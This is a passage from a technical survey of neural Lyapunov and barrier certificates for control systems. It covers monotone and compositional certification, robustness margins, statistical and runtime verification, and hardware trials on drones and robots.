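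*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* turns this into a general method. It uses a barrier $B$ that is also monotone, with low values on the safe side, and it divides the states into cells. For each cell it checks only the lowest corner $a$ and the highest corner $b$:

$$B(a)\le\delta\ \Rightarrow\ B(f(b))\le\delta.$$

If some state $x$ in the cell has $B(x)\le\delta$, then $B(a)\le\delta$, because $a$ lies below $x$. The check then gives $B(f(b))\le\delta$, and $f(x)$ lies below $f(b)$, so $B(f(x))\le\delta$. This argument uses only the corners $a$ and $b$, although a cell in 1,000 dimensions has $2^{1000}$ corners.

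The paper also proves that if a monotone system is safe, and raising any variable of an unsafe state always gives another unsafe state, then a monotone barrier exists. The search can therefore be limited to monotone barriers in such cases. The method needs only a simulator that returns $f(x)$ for any chosen $x$, not the system's equations.

The method can avoid very small cells by looking several steps ahead. The condition then requires only that if $B$ has been at or below $\delta$ for $K$ consecutive states, where $K$ is a parameter, it is also at or below $\delta$ at the next state. The network first takes the largest of its inputs, or of several weighted sums of them, which lets it handle thousands of variables. Two older designs for monotone networks produced no certificate within 12 hours on either of the two systems used to test them.

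| System | State variables | $K$ | Samples | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators on a power-grid network | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 |
| Lotka–Volterra population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Ribosome flow (protein production) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 |

Every sample count in the table equals $n+3K+1$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. The $n$ probably comes from covering the unsafe set, which takes one cell per variable because a state in each of these systems is unsafe if any one variable exceeds its limit. The rest is consistent with a few simulated runs of $K$ steps each. The sample count therefore grows linearly with the number of variables, but $K$ can contribute more, as it does for the traffic model.

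The theorem behind the linear growth assumes that the initial number of cells doesn't depend on $n$, and it covers only one of the method's two ways of refining them. It also doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. With $K=1$, a traffic model with two variables needed 103,000 cells, so a small system with a small margin can need almost as many cells as a system with 1,000 variables.

The paper's comparison with other tools is less informative than it seems. FOSSIL certified the population model with two variables but not with three, even in 12 hours, whereas in Yarbrough and colleagues' tests it reached seven variables on the epidemic model. Neither FOSSIL nor the other competing method uses monotonicity, so both were solving a harder problem.

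### Building a certificate from parts

A large system often consists of many small, weakly connected ones. A certificate for each part, together with a bound on how strongly the parts affect each other, can then prove the whole system stable.

The ring of running examples shows how this works, this time in continuous time:

$$\dot x_i=-x_i+x_i^3+0.1\,x_{i+1}.$$

Use $V=\max_i|x_i|$ and look at the variable with the largest absolute value, $m$. Its neighbour's absolute value is at most $m$, so

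$$\dot V\le -m+m^3+0.1\,m=-m\,(0.9-m^2),$$

which is negative as long as $m$ is between 0 and about 0.949. The check involves only one variable and its neighbour, so its cost doesn't depend on the length of the ring. The answer is also exact here, because the ring is in balance when every variable equals $\sqrt{0.9}$.

This kind of argument can fail on a stable system. Suppose two copies are connected more strongly and with opposite signs, by $+1.2\,x_2$ in the first equation and $-1.2\,x_1$ in the second. At $x_1=x_2=0.5$, the first variable grows at a rate of 0.225, so the maximum rises and the proof fails. But the two connections cancel in $x_1^2+x_2^2$, and this sum falls from every state with both variables between −1 and 1, except the target. The argument by parts uses only the strength of each connection, so it cannot account for the cancellation.

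Liu, Meng and co-authors applied the idea to neural Lyapunov functions in 2024, using one network for each part of an interconnected system. This let them certify systems that were too large for an SMT solver to check as a whole.

Also in 2024, Mandal, Amir and co-authors divided up the task instead of the system. For a spacecraft controlled by a neural network, they trained a sequence of certificates, each of which proves that the craft gets safely from one region to the next. If every stage ends inside the region where the next one begins, the proofs combine into a proof for the whole task. Each certificate is easier to find and check because it covers only one stage. But every stage still has all the state variables, so the approach doesn't reduce the growth in the number of boxes.

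### How common is such structure?

Many systems in which something flows or spreads through a network are monotone. The monotonicity paper lists traffic, queues, chemical reactions, populations and supply chains, and the epidemic model above is also monotone. Their safety limits are usually of the right kind too, because the danger is too many cars or too high a concentration.

Machines that move are mostly different. Let $p$ be a position error and $v$ the speed at which it changes. A controller that corrects the error pushes against it:

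$$\dot p=v,\qquad \dot v=-kp-dv,$$

with positive constants $k$ and $d$. A larger $p$ makes $v$ smaller, so the system does not preserve order. Measuring $v$ in the opposite direction just moves the minus sign to the first equation. With enough damping, a change of coordinates can restore monotonicity, but a system that overshoots its target and swings back has no such coordinates. This applies to drones, robot arms and cart-poles under most controllers. The power-grid result avoids the problem by using a model with one variable per node, an angle, and no inertia.

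The paper argues that the restriction loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The embedding replaces each variable with a lower and an upper limit and tracks how these limits move, so it follows a box instead of a single state. This box can grow even while the state approaches its target. Consider a system with two variables whose state rotates 45 degrees around the target and moves 10% closer to it at every step. After ten steps, the state is at 35% of its original distance. But a square box around the target has to grow by 27% at each step to contain the rotated square, so after ten steps it is eleven times as wide as at the start. The embedding therefore can't prove that this system stays near its target, although a one-line proof with a quadratic function can.

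Systems with weakly connected parts are more common than monotone systems. Likely examples are vehicle fleets and the zones of a building. The joints of a robot arm are strongly connected, because moving one joint disturbs the others. For single machines like this, the certified examples here go no higher than four to six variables, and the proved regions for six variables are small.

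## Does a proof about the model hold for the physical system?

The proofs so far are about equations, so they hold for a machine only if it moves as the equations describe or if the proof includes a margin that covers the difference. There is always some difference, because the parameters are slightly wrong, wind and friction act on the machine, the computer reacts late and only at intervals, the motors have limits, and the controller works from an estimate of the state.

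In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone flew down a cluttered hallway at a requested speed of 1 metre per second while a safety filter steered it around obstacles. In theory, the value of a valid barrier never drops below zero, but it did so slightly in flight, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing observations. The drone still kept its distance from every obstacle.

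A small parameter error can also invalidate an envelope. Suppose a verifier proves that $V=|x|$ falls everywhere up to 0.95 for the running example, $\dot x=-x+x^3$, but the real system is $\dot x=-x+1.2x^3$. The proof is correct for the model, but the real state returns to 0 only from within 0.913, and at 0.95 it moves outwards at a rate of 0.079. An envelope of 0.9 would still be valid despite the error.

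### A margin for bounded disturbances

Let the real system be $\dot x=f(x,\pi(x))+d$, where all we know about the disturbance $d$ is that its size is at most $\delta(x)$. The disturbance can raise the rate of change of $V$ by at most $\|\nabla V\|\,\delta$, so it is enough to prove

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))+\|\nabla V(x)\|\,\delta(x)<0.$$

Wei and co-authors base their training loss on this condition, which covers every disturbance within the limit, including one that an adversary chooses. It also covers parameter errors, since a wrong coefficient produces a bounded error at each state.

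With $\delta=0.1$, the condition in the running example is $-|x|+|x|^3+0.1<0$, which holds for $|x|$ between about 0.101 and 0.945. The envelope shrinks from $|x|<1$ to $|x|<0.945$, and the proof now shows only that the state gets within 0.101 of the target. Above $\delta=0.385$ the condition fails for every $x$. A steady push of 0.39 does drive the state out of the old envelope from every starting point inside it, so this failure is not an artefact of the method.

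Published margins for disturbances can be very small. Wei and colleagues certify a planar quadrotor against horizontal wind, and their condition fails only inside a ball of radius 0.12 around the target. But they assume the wind accelerates the drone by at most 0.003 m/s², compared with 9.81 m/s² for gravity. Tilting the drone by less than a fiftieth of a degree has the same effect. The verifier can't check whether this limit is realistic, so it has to come from measurements. A higher limit leaves a smaller safety envelope.

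### When the disturbance is random

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so no $\delta$ covers it. Here the certificate is a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected future value is never above its present value. For $dx=f(x)\,dt+\sigma\,dW$, where $W$ is a continuous random walk and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, the expected rate of change of $V$ is

$$\mathcal G V(x)=V'(x)f(x)+\tfrac12\sigma^2V''(x).$$

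The second term is there because noise raises the average of a curve that bends upwards. For instance, $(x+1)^2$ and $(x-1)^2$ average to $x^2+1$.

To derive Kong and co-authors' bound of $1-1/\beta$, we stop the system when it first reaches either the goal or an unsafe state. $V$ starts at 1 or less and falls on average until then, so its average value at the stop is at most 1. $V$ is also never negative and is at least $\beta$ on the unsafe states, so if the system stops at an unsafe state with probability $p$, that average is at least $\beta p$. Therefore $p\le1/\beta$.

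In the running example with added noise of $\sigma=0.1$, the bound on the probability of failure depends on the choice of certificate. The system starts in $|x|\le0.2$, the goal is $|x|\le0.125$, and states with $|x|\ge0.9$ are unsafe. The certificate $V=x^2/0.04$ is at most 1 at the start and at least $\beta=20.25$ on the unsafe states. Its expected rate of change is $25(-2x^2+2x^4+0.01)$, which is negative for $|x|$ between 0.071 and 0.997, so the probability of failure is at most 4.9%. Using $V=x^4/0.0016$ instead raises $\beta$ to 410 and lowers the bound to 0.24%. The true probability is below one in a billion billion, so a trained network has plenty of room to improve the bound.

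Older neural supermartingales worked in discrete time. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) shows why such proofs don't transfer to continuous time. A discrete system that loses half its value at each step averages 50% of its starting value after one unit of time, but the continuous system with the same coefficient averages 61%. The paper certifies two systems with two state variables each, and a verification pass took about 15 seconds for one and 21 seconds for the other. It also bounds the probability that the state stays at its target forever. This bound assumes that the noise vanishes at the target, but the noise in the paper's pendulum example is constant, and constant noise eventually pushes the state out of any bounded region.

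Kong and colleagues measured how the computation grows with the number of variables, using a system whose noise is proportional to its state. Their full proof covers every state and guarantees a 95% chance of success, while their statistical method uses a million random states.

| State variables | Cells in full proof | Time, full proof | Time, statistical | States the statistical method may miss |
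|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min | 93 s | 0.013% |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 10 | – | – | 94 s | 0.013% |

Kong and colleagues did not attempt the full ten-variable proof. Training the controller and certificate together took 23 hours for the three-variable tilt-rotor model, which has much more complicated dynamics.

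### Certificates from samples

Like Chen and co-authors' method, the statistical method freezes everything except the last layer of a trained network. A linear program can then find values for the $w$ remaining weights that satisfy the certificate conditions at all $N$ sampled states. If

$$N\ge\frac{2\,(\ln(1/\eta)+w)}{\epsilon},$$

then with confidence $1-\eta$ the conditions hold everywhere except on a share $\epsilon$ of the states. For 33 weights, $\eta=10^{-9}$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, this takes about 107,000 samples, whether the system has two variables or two hundred.

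Even if the condition fails on only a small share of the states, the chance of failure may not be small. With $\alpha(h)=10h$, the invalid barrier $1.20-|x|$ from the first section violates its condition on less than 0.2% of its set, so it is compatible with a guarantee at $\epsilon=0.002$. But those states lie at the edge of the set, which is where a misbehaving core pushes the system.

Kong and colleagues still use the system's equations to evaluate the conditions at each sample. Recorded data can replace the equations if the system moves in steps without noise, since $V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)V(x)$ requires only the state $x$ and the next state $x^+$. With noise, we would need many recordings from the same state to estimate the average. To cover the states between the samples as well, we need a known limit on how fast the dynamics can change, and Kong and colleagues note that some methods of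 this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of variables. (The monotone method, which queries a simulator, avoids this because monotonicity covers the gaps.)

### Proofs about a learned model

Another approach is to fit a model to the data and prove the certificate for the model. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) represents the dynamics by a neural network and trains a controller and a Lyapunov function for it. As with the quadrotor benchmark of the verification competition, the proof holds for the real system only if there is a guaranteed bound on the dynamics network's error, which can serve as $\delta$ in the margin condition.

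According to *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026), earlier work bounded the model's error using a *Lipschitz constant*, which is a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose a network imitates the running example on $|x|\le1$ with an error of at most 0.005 at every sample, and neither function changes faster than 2 per unit of distance. The error can grow by up to 4 per unit of distance from the nearest sample, so keeping it below 0.1 takes 43 evenly spaced samples. With six state variables, the same spacing takes about six billion. The data also can't establish the real system's Lipschitz constant, since the system could change abruptly between two samples.

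Hu and colleagues need far less data because they assume more. They take the dynamics to be $\dot x=A\,Z(x,u)$, where $Z$ is a known list of terms, such as $x$, $\sin x$ and $u$, and only the coefficients $A$ are unknown. From the recorded terms $Z_0$ and the noisy rates of change $X_1$ they estimate $\hat A=X_1Z_0^\dagger$, where $Z_0^\dagger$ is a right inverse of $Z_0$. If a matrix $\Delta$ bounds the total measurement error, it is enough to prove

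$$2\,\nabla V\,\hat A Z+\alpha\,\|\Delta^\top\nabla V^\top\|^2+\frac1\alpha\,\|Z_0^\dagger Z\|^2<0.$$

The first term is twice the rate of change under the estimated model. The other two bound the effect of any coefficient error consistent with the data. They come from the inequality $2ab\le\alpha a^2+b^2/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number learned together with the networks.

On a simulated pendulum, 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 were enough for certification. More samples don't shrink the margin, because $\Delta$ has to allow for the case where all the errors point the same way. Hu and colleagues report that certification becomes harder as data accumulate, though it still succeeded with 1,000 samples. The guarantee fails if $Z$ lacks a term that the real system has, such as an unexpected kind of friction. It covers errors in the original data but not disturbances during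 operation. Near the target, Hu and colleagues estimate the curvature of the dynamics from sampled states, so that part of the argument is not a full proof.

### Sampling, delay and motors

A computer recomputes the control at intervals and holds it constant in between. With the barrier $1.19-|x|$ and a core that always pushes outwards, the safety filter allows a control of 0.19 at $x=1.00$. If the computer holds that value for 0.52 units of time, the state passes 1.1915, and no allowed control can bring it back.

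A margin fixes this too. Let $\varphi=\nabla h\cdot(f+gu)+\alpha h$, the quantity the filter keeps at or above zero. If $\varphi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the state moves at speed at most $v$, then $\varphi$ can fall by at most $LvT$ during an interval of length $T$. So the filter should require $\varphi\ge LvT$ at the start of each interval. In the example, $T=0.01$ gives a margin of about 0.04, and the widest valid barrier shrinks from 1.1915 to about 1.18.

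A safety filter can compensate for a known delay by predicting the state. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) adds a steering delay of 0.11 seconds to a model car, which travels a third of a metre in that time at 3 metres per second. The filter uses the model to predict the state that will result from the command it has already issued, and evaluates the certificate at that state. If the prediction is exact, the guarantee still holds. Any prediction error acts like an error in the state estimate.

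Motor limits are the easiest mismatch to handle, because the tanh output described earlier enforces them. Hu and colleagues apply the smaller of the two limits in both directions, so they would treat a motor with a range of −2 to +10 as if its range were −2 to +2. A motor also takes time to reach the commanded force. To account for this lag, the model must include the motor's own state, which increases the computation needed for verification.

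### When the controller sees only sensor outputs

Suppose the controller receives an estimate $\hat x$ that is never more than $e$ away from the true state. Then the condition to prove is

$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(\hat x))<0\qquad\text{for all } \hat x \text{ with } \|\hat x-x\|\le e.$$

The estimate becomes an extra input for the verifier, which doubles the number of inputs. In the running example with control $u=-0.4\hat x$, an estimation error of up to 0.05 acts as a disturbance of up to 0.02 and moves the edge of the envelope from 1.183 to 1.176. A controller that reacts more strongly amplifies the error more.

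*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) includes the estimator in the proof instead of assuming a limit on its error. The method trains a neural *observer*, a program that updates the state estimate from each new measurement, together with the controller and the Lyapunov function. The resulting controllers for a pendulum and a planar quadrotor were the first neural controllers with such a proof. The proof has to cover both the true state and the estimate, so the quadrotor's six variables become twelve. It also needs a formula that gives the measurement for every state. This is simple for an angle sensor, but a camera image also depends on the lighting and on everything else in view. The practical substitute is to measure the vision system's errors on test images, but this doesn't bound the error on the next image.

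*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) keeps camera images out of the proof. A large model processes images and instructions and outputs a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons chooses the action from this list and readings from dedicated safety sensors, such as eleven distances from a laser scanner. The verifier looks for regions of sensor readings where the small network never picks a forbidden action, whatever the large model outputs. A misread image can't cause a forbidden action there. Outside those regions, a runtime shield checks the actions. The guarantee is weaker than a barrier certificate's because it covers one action at a time, not where the robot ends up. It is also probabilistic, since the verifier allows a small share of errors in the regions it certifies, and it depends on correctly calibrated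 sensors.

### What has run on hardware

*Enumeration-Guided Training* reports one of the few trials that combine a neural certificate, a proof of that certificate and a physical machine. The researchers used the same certificate they had proved to filter steering commands from an ordinary path-following controller on a RoboRacer, a small autonomous race car, and drove it on a real track it had not seen before. When the filter rejects a command, a backup controller steers towards the centre of the corridor. The proof covers a model of the car, so whether it holds on the real track also depends on the car's localisation and on the delay prediction. One car on a track is modest evidence of how well such proofs carry over to physical systems in general.

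Other recent trials used learned components on more complicated robots without proving a neural certificate. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Unitree Go2 robot dog with 36 state variables jumped across a gap while a learned filter modified the commands of a walking controller. The researchers tested each filter in 1,000 simulated episodes. A filter trained only to avoid failure rarely completed the jump, and one trained to reach the far side often got there but could fall on landing. The new filter, which requires the robot to reach the far side and stay safe afterwards, succeeded much more often, and the physical robot repeated the jump. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) ran a learned barrier on a robot moving among pedestrians. That barrier relies on assumptions about how pedestrians move, and a proof about the robot could not guarantee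 them.

In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a network learns the dynamics instead of the certificate. The method was tested on a 38-gram Crazyflie drone that had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each obstacle. During the flight, the network learned the difference between the model and the real drone from about the last 60 seconds of data. This addresses the model error directly, but a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the trial avoided most of the sensing problem.

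*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) compares a controller that has a Lyapunov proof for a linear model with two neural controllers that had only passed statistical tests in simulation. The tests established with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation, which requires at least 459 runs without a failure. On a physical cart-pole, all three controllers coped with a high-power fan. On a physical quadrotor, the fan made the controller with the proof fail, while both neural controllers completed the course. The proof did not apply to the conditions of the quadrotor test because the linear model left out the drone's nonlinear behaviour and the wind.

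Passing the statistical tests did not guarantee success either. Neural controllers from the first stage of training had passed the same tests on a smaller region, but one could not stabilise the real cart-pole, and neither of the two quadrotor versions completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The final controllers had trained on larger regions, 6 times the size of the proved region for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor, and this seems to have helped them tolerate the difference between simulation and reality.

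In Corsi and colleagues' simulations, the robots never violated a safety requirement while the shield was running. The team then put the indoor navigation policy on a wheeled robot, the Hello Robot Stretch, without retraining it, so the small network on the robot was the one they had verified. However, they had verified a rule about single actions, not a Lyapunov function or a barrier.

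## What guarantee remains when the full check cannot be finished?

An attempt to prove a certificate can run out of time on a system with only four state variables, and the designers of many published certificates never try. They test the certificate on samples or check it piece by piece while the system runs. Both methods give a guarantee, but a narrower one than a proof would.

### What 10,000 passing samples show

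Suppose a certificate violates its condition on a share $p$ of the states, and we test $n$ states drawn independently at random. All of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$, which is below 5% once $pn$ exceeds $\ln 20\approx3$. So if all $n$ pass, then with 95% confidence the failing share is below about $3/n$, or 0.03% for $n=10{,}000$. Reducing the chance of error from 5% to one in a billion only changes the 3 to 20.7, which raises the bound to about 0.2% for the same $n$.

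The sampled states must be new, because training has already removed the violations at the states it used. The formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which makes the test attractive for large systems. But a wide region can fill a small share of the volume. In twelve dimensions, a region half as wide as its box along every axis fills only 1/4,096 of the box. If the condition failed throughout that region, all 10,000 samples would still miss it about 9% of the time.

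The bound also extends to tests in which some samples fail. Lin and Bansal (2023) use the binomial formula to calculate it in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. If $k$ of $n$ samples fail, they find the failure rate $\epsilon$ at which the probability of $k$ or fewer failures is $\beta$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the true failure rate is at most $\epsilon$. Five failures in 10,000 samples give a limit of about 0.1%.

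### A tiny share that every run reaches

With $\alpha(h)=100h$, the condition for the invalid barrier $1.20-|x|$ fails only where $|x|$ exceeds about 1.1997. This is 0.023% of the barrier's set, even less than the 0.2% mentioned earlier. A test on 10,000 random states has about a one in ten chance of sampling no state where the condition fails.

If the core always outputs $u=+0.5$, the system moves outwards from any positive state, and as before the filter lets it pass 1.1915, the point of no return. Every run from a positive state therefore fails, even though only 0.023% of the states fail the condition. This can happen without a hostile core, since a core trained for speed may well learn to run along the edge of what the filter allows. If the core kept the system near the target, no run would reach the strip.

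Sampling whole runs tests safety more directly. Lin and Bansal simulate the learned safety controller from each sampled state and count the runs that end up unsafe, so their $\epsilon$ limits the share of starting states from which this controller fails. The result holds only for that controller and distribution of starting states. A safety filter is supposed to work with any core, and runs with a gentle core cannot establish that, however many are sampled.

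### Fitting a certificate to samples

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the certificate was fixed before sampling. The scenario approach covers certificates that an optimiser fits to the samples themselves, but it requires more samples. For the 33-weight example in the previous section, Kong and colleagues' formula requires about 107,000 samples, while a fixed network would need about 20,700 for the same guarantee. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the violation level in such a guarantee limits the risk at a new state, and the confidence level covers the chance that the samples were unrepresentative.

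Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train all of a network's weights on sampled trajectories and bound the chance that a new trajectory breaks the certificate. The bound depends on how many of the trajectories would have been enough to produce the same network. If a few would have been enough, the rest act as fresh tests, and the bound is tight. For a system with two state variables, 1,000 trajectories gave bounds between 2.6% and 4.4%, depending on the property. Training took two to four hours on average.

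Checking the same 1,000 trajectories for safety without a certificate gave a limit of 1.1% in a few seconds. The certificate was therefore weaker evidence of safety than the simulations it was based on, but it does provide a function that engineers might later use to design a controller.

Rickard and colleagues also tested an older method that seeks a stronger guarantee, a certificate that holds for every trajectory. It requires a known limit on how fast the functions involved can change. The method needed 257,149 samples for a motor with two state variables. For a system with four, even $10^{19}$ samples would have given a confidence of only $10^{-30}$.

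In conformal prediction, we compute how far the certificate falls short of its condition at each of $n$ held-out states and set the safety margin to the largest shortfall. The shortfall at a new state from the same distribution exceeds that margin with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, averaged over the possible held-out sets. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses this idea to choose the margin for a neural control barrier function.

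Lin and Bansal prove that the usual form of conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach, so it gives no stronger guarantee. Either method lets a designer accept a few failures in exchange for a larger envelope. In a system of three cars avoiding each other, with nine state variables, lowering the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the envelope by 45%.

### Estimating the worst state

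Statistical methods can also estimate how severe the worst violation is. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate the largest value of $\dot V$ between two levels of $V$. If that maximum is negative, $V$ decreases at every state between those levels.

The program runs many noisy gradient searches towards high values of $\dot V$, sorts the results into blocks and keeps the maximum of each block. Extreme-value theory predicts the shape of the distribution of such maxima. When the true maximum is finite and the peak is regular, the fitted distribution has an upper end at

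$$z^*=\mu-\sigma/\xi,$$

where $\mu$ is its location, $\sigma$ its scale and $\xi<0$ its shape. The program refits the distribution to resampled data to get an upper confidence limit on $z^*$, and accepts the region if that limit is below zero and the fit passes a standard test.

This claim about every state depends on the searches having explored the region well enough. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run generally can't establish that they have, and they call the result a conditional certificate. A narrow peak that no search came near would not appear in the data.

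The extrapolation also gets harder as the system's dimension $N$ grows. For an ordinary rounded peak, $\xi=-2/N$, so with $N=500$ the upper end lies 250 scale units above $\mu$. If the fit returned −0.003 instead of −0.004, the upper end would move to 333 scale units above $\mu$.

SCORE accepted a region for a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. However, the candidate was not a neural network and the system was linear. Standard software already handles linear systems of that size, so the result mainly shows that the procedure can run at that scale. On the two-variable Van der Pol oscillator, SCORE certified 83% of the true region of attraction, compared with 95% for an exact sum-of-squares check of the same kind of polynomial.

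### Verifying only what lies just ahead

A system visits very few of its possible states. With six state variables, a grid with 100 points per axis has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space needs about 100. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that takes advantage of this by verifying a barrier during operation, and only in the region that the system could reach soon.

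At every observation, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes a region that is certain to contain every state the system can reach within the look-ahead time. This takes the equations of motion and the limits on the control, but not the controller itself.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for that long whatever the core does.
3. Otherwise, the monitor finds the pieces of the surface $h=0$ inside the region and checks the barrier condition on each one.
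4. If a piece fails, the monitor raises an alarm.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the time between observations and $h_s$ the warning time the user wants. The monitor has to look $2\varepsilon+h_s$ ahead, because computing a verdict may take up to $\varepsilon$ and the next verdict arrives another $\varepsilon$ later. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict then means the certificate holds along the actual path for at least another $h_s$. The guarantee expires after that time unless a new verdict renews it.

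The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, with six state variables and an observation every 0.1 seconds. The average computation time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, even with a look-ahead of 20 seconds. But the theorem holds only if every step finishes in time, so the slowest step matters more than the average. Steps are likely to be slowest near the boundary, where there are more pieces to check.

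For one barrier, with eight layers of 16 neurons, the full verifier SEEV returned no result in two hours, and the monitor found violations during the runs. For another barrier, which was invalid, the monitor raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second look-ahead and in 181 with a 20-second one. A longer look-ahead gives an earlier warning, but it also covers more states the satellite would never have visited.

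After an alarm, a fail-safe must take over and keep the system safe from its current state. As in the Simplex architecture, that state must be in the fail-safe's recoverable set. In the running example with the invalid barrier and a core that pushes outwards, a look-ahead of 0.1 units of time sets off the alarm at about $x=1.11$, where a full push inwards still works. With a look-ahead of 0.005, the alarm would come after $x=1.1915$, when no input can keep the system safe. The warning time must therefore be at least as long as the fail-safe needs to act, for instance to stop a vehicle. The fail-safe also needs its own proof. Henzinger and colleagues concede that a fail-safe may react too late if the system is already close to the boundary.

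### Betting against the certificate

The look-ahead monitor relies on a model, but the earlier monitors in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) do not. They check the conditions at the states the system visits, estimate how soon a violation might occur, and feed the violations back into training. This can improve a certificate but doesn't prove that it is valid.

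Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, get a statistical guarantee without a model, for systems with random dynamics. Their barrier $B$ is at least 1 on the unsafe states and must not rise on average. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at every step that $B$ will rise, so the stake becomes

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\,\big(1+\lambda_t\,(B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t))\big),$$

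where the program chooses the size of the bet $\lambda_t\ge0$ before it sees the next state. If the certificate is valid, the bets don't pay on average. The argument that gave the $1/\beta$ bound in the previous section then shows that the stake ever reaches 20 with a probability of at most 5%. An alarm at 20 is therefore false in at most 5% of runs.

Monitoring only the value of $B$ is equivalent to betting $\lambda_t=1/B(x_t)$, which makes the stake equal to $B(x_t)/B(x_0)$. If $B$ starts at 0.1, the alarm comes only when $B$ reaches 2, although the system may be unsafe once $B$ reaches 1. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt the bets to the recent trend and stop betting while $B$ is falling.

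This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. As Cao and colleagues point out, the system can enter the unsafe region without any alarm. When the look-ahead monitor raises no alarm, the system is guaranteed to be safe for a short time, though the monitor's alarms may be false. In a test on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions, evaluating the barrier and updating the stake took 0.43 milliseconds per step, and a fixed intervention after each alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs.

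| Check | What a pass establishes | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | The condition holds at every state in the region | Equations | The equations are wrong |
| $n$ random states | With 95% confidence, it fails on less than $3/n$ of the states | Equations or a simulator | Runs head for the failing states |
| $n$ random runs | With 95% confidence, less than $3/n$ of such runs fail | Simulator or real system | The core or the starting states change |
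| SCORE | The estimated worst value of $\dot V$ is negative | Equations | The searches missed the worst state |
| Look-ahead monitor | The certificate holds on the path for a fixed time | Equations, control limits, a fail-safe | The fail-safe is too slow |
| Betting monitor | Very little, since only an alarm is evidence | Observed states | The system becomes unsafe without an alarm |

### One barrier for every obstacle

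In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (November 2026) combined sampled checks with a look-ahead on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. They wanted to train a barrier once and use it on any map, so the network receives the state relative to a single obstacle, and the safety filter applies the network to each obstacle in turn.

Bhave and Khound prove that a barrier verified in such coordinates is valid for every obstacle if the coordinates contain enough information to predict their own change. Distance and speed alone are not enough. A drone approaching an obstacle from below can brake only by cutting its thrust, so gravity limits its braking, while one approaching from above can brake with its motors. They therefore also include the direction of gravity relative to the drone.

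The quadrotor's barrier condition was checked on random states near the surface $h=0$. It held for at least 99.9% of them in general flight and for 99.1% when the drone was not rotating. Because the condition fails at some states, the theorem doesn't apply to the barrier as a whole.

In flight, a second program simulates each command before the drone carries it out. One version looks a single 0.05-second step ahead, and another adds 26 steps of braking. Either version rejects the command if the barrier would become negative, and the drone then uses a stricter command or brakes fully. Bhave and Khound started the drone at rest 576 times, on maps with one to four spherical obstacles, and had no collisions with either version. Without this check, five of the 576 runs ended in a collision, with the drone overlapping the obstacle by at most 6.6 cm. If we treat the runs as independent, the binomial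 formula shows that five collisions are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 1.8%.

Without the barrier, the check did worse, and 10 or 23 of 288 runs collided, depending on the version. The barrier is not enough on its own either, partly because its condition applies at every instant, while the drone holds each command for 0.05 seconds. Bhave and Khound say their results depend partly on uncertified devices.

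Starting at rest is also the easy case. In another test, the drone started close to an obstacle and flew towards it at up to 2.8 metres per second. The barrier classed 48 of the 288 starts as safe, and none of those led to a collision. A hand-designed barrier with the longer check classed only 27 as safe, also with no collisions. Even if the true collision rate were 6%, a run of 48 starts would have no collisions about one time in twenty.

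## Can a certificate pass the check and still be wrong?

Yes, even if the equations of the system are exactly right. The verifier usually reasons about exact numbers, while the deployed controller rounds them. The proof usually skips a small neighbourhood of the target. And the verifier is a program, which can have bugs. (The slope of a ReLU network at a kink is less of a worry, as long as the bounds cover both sides of it.)

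### Rounding in the network that runs

Computers store most numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps about seven, so adding 1 to $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) gives $2^{24}$ again. The order of operations then matters, because $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 but $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ gives 1.

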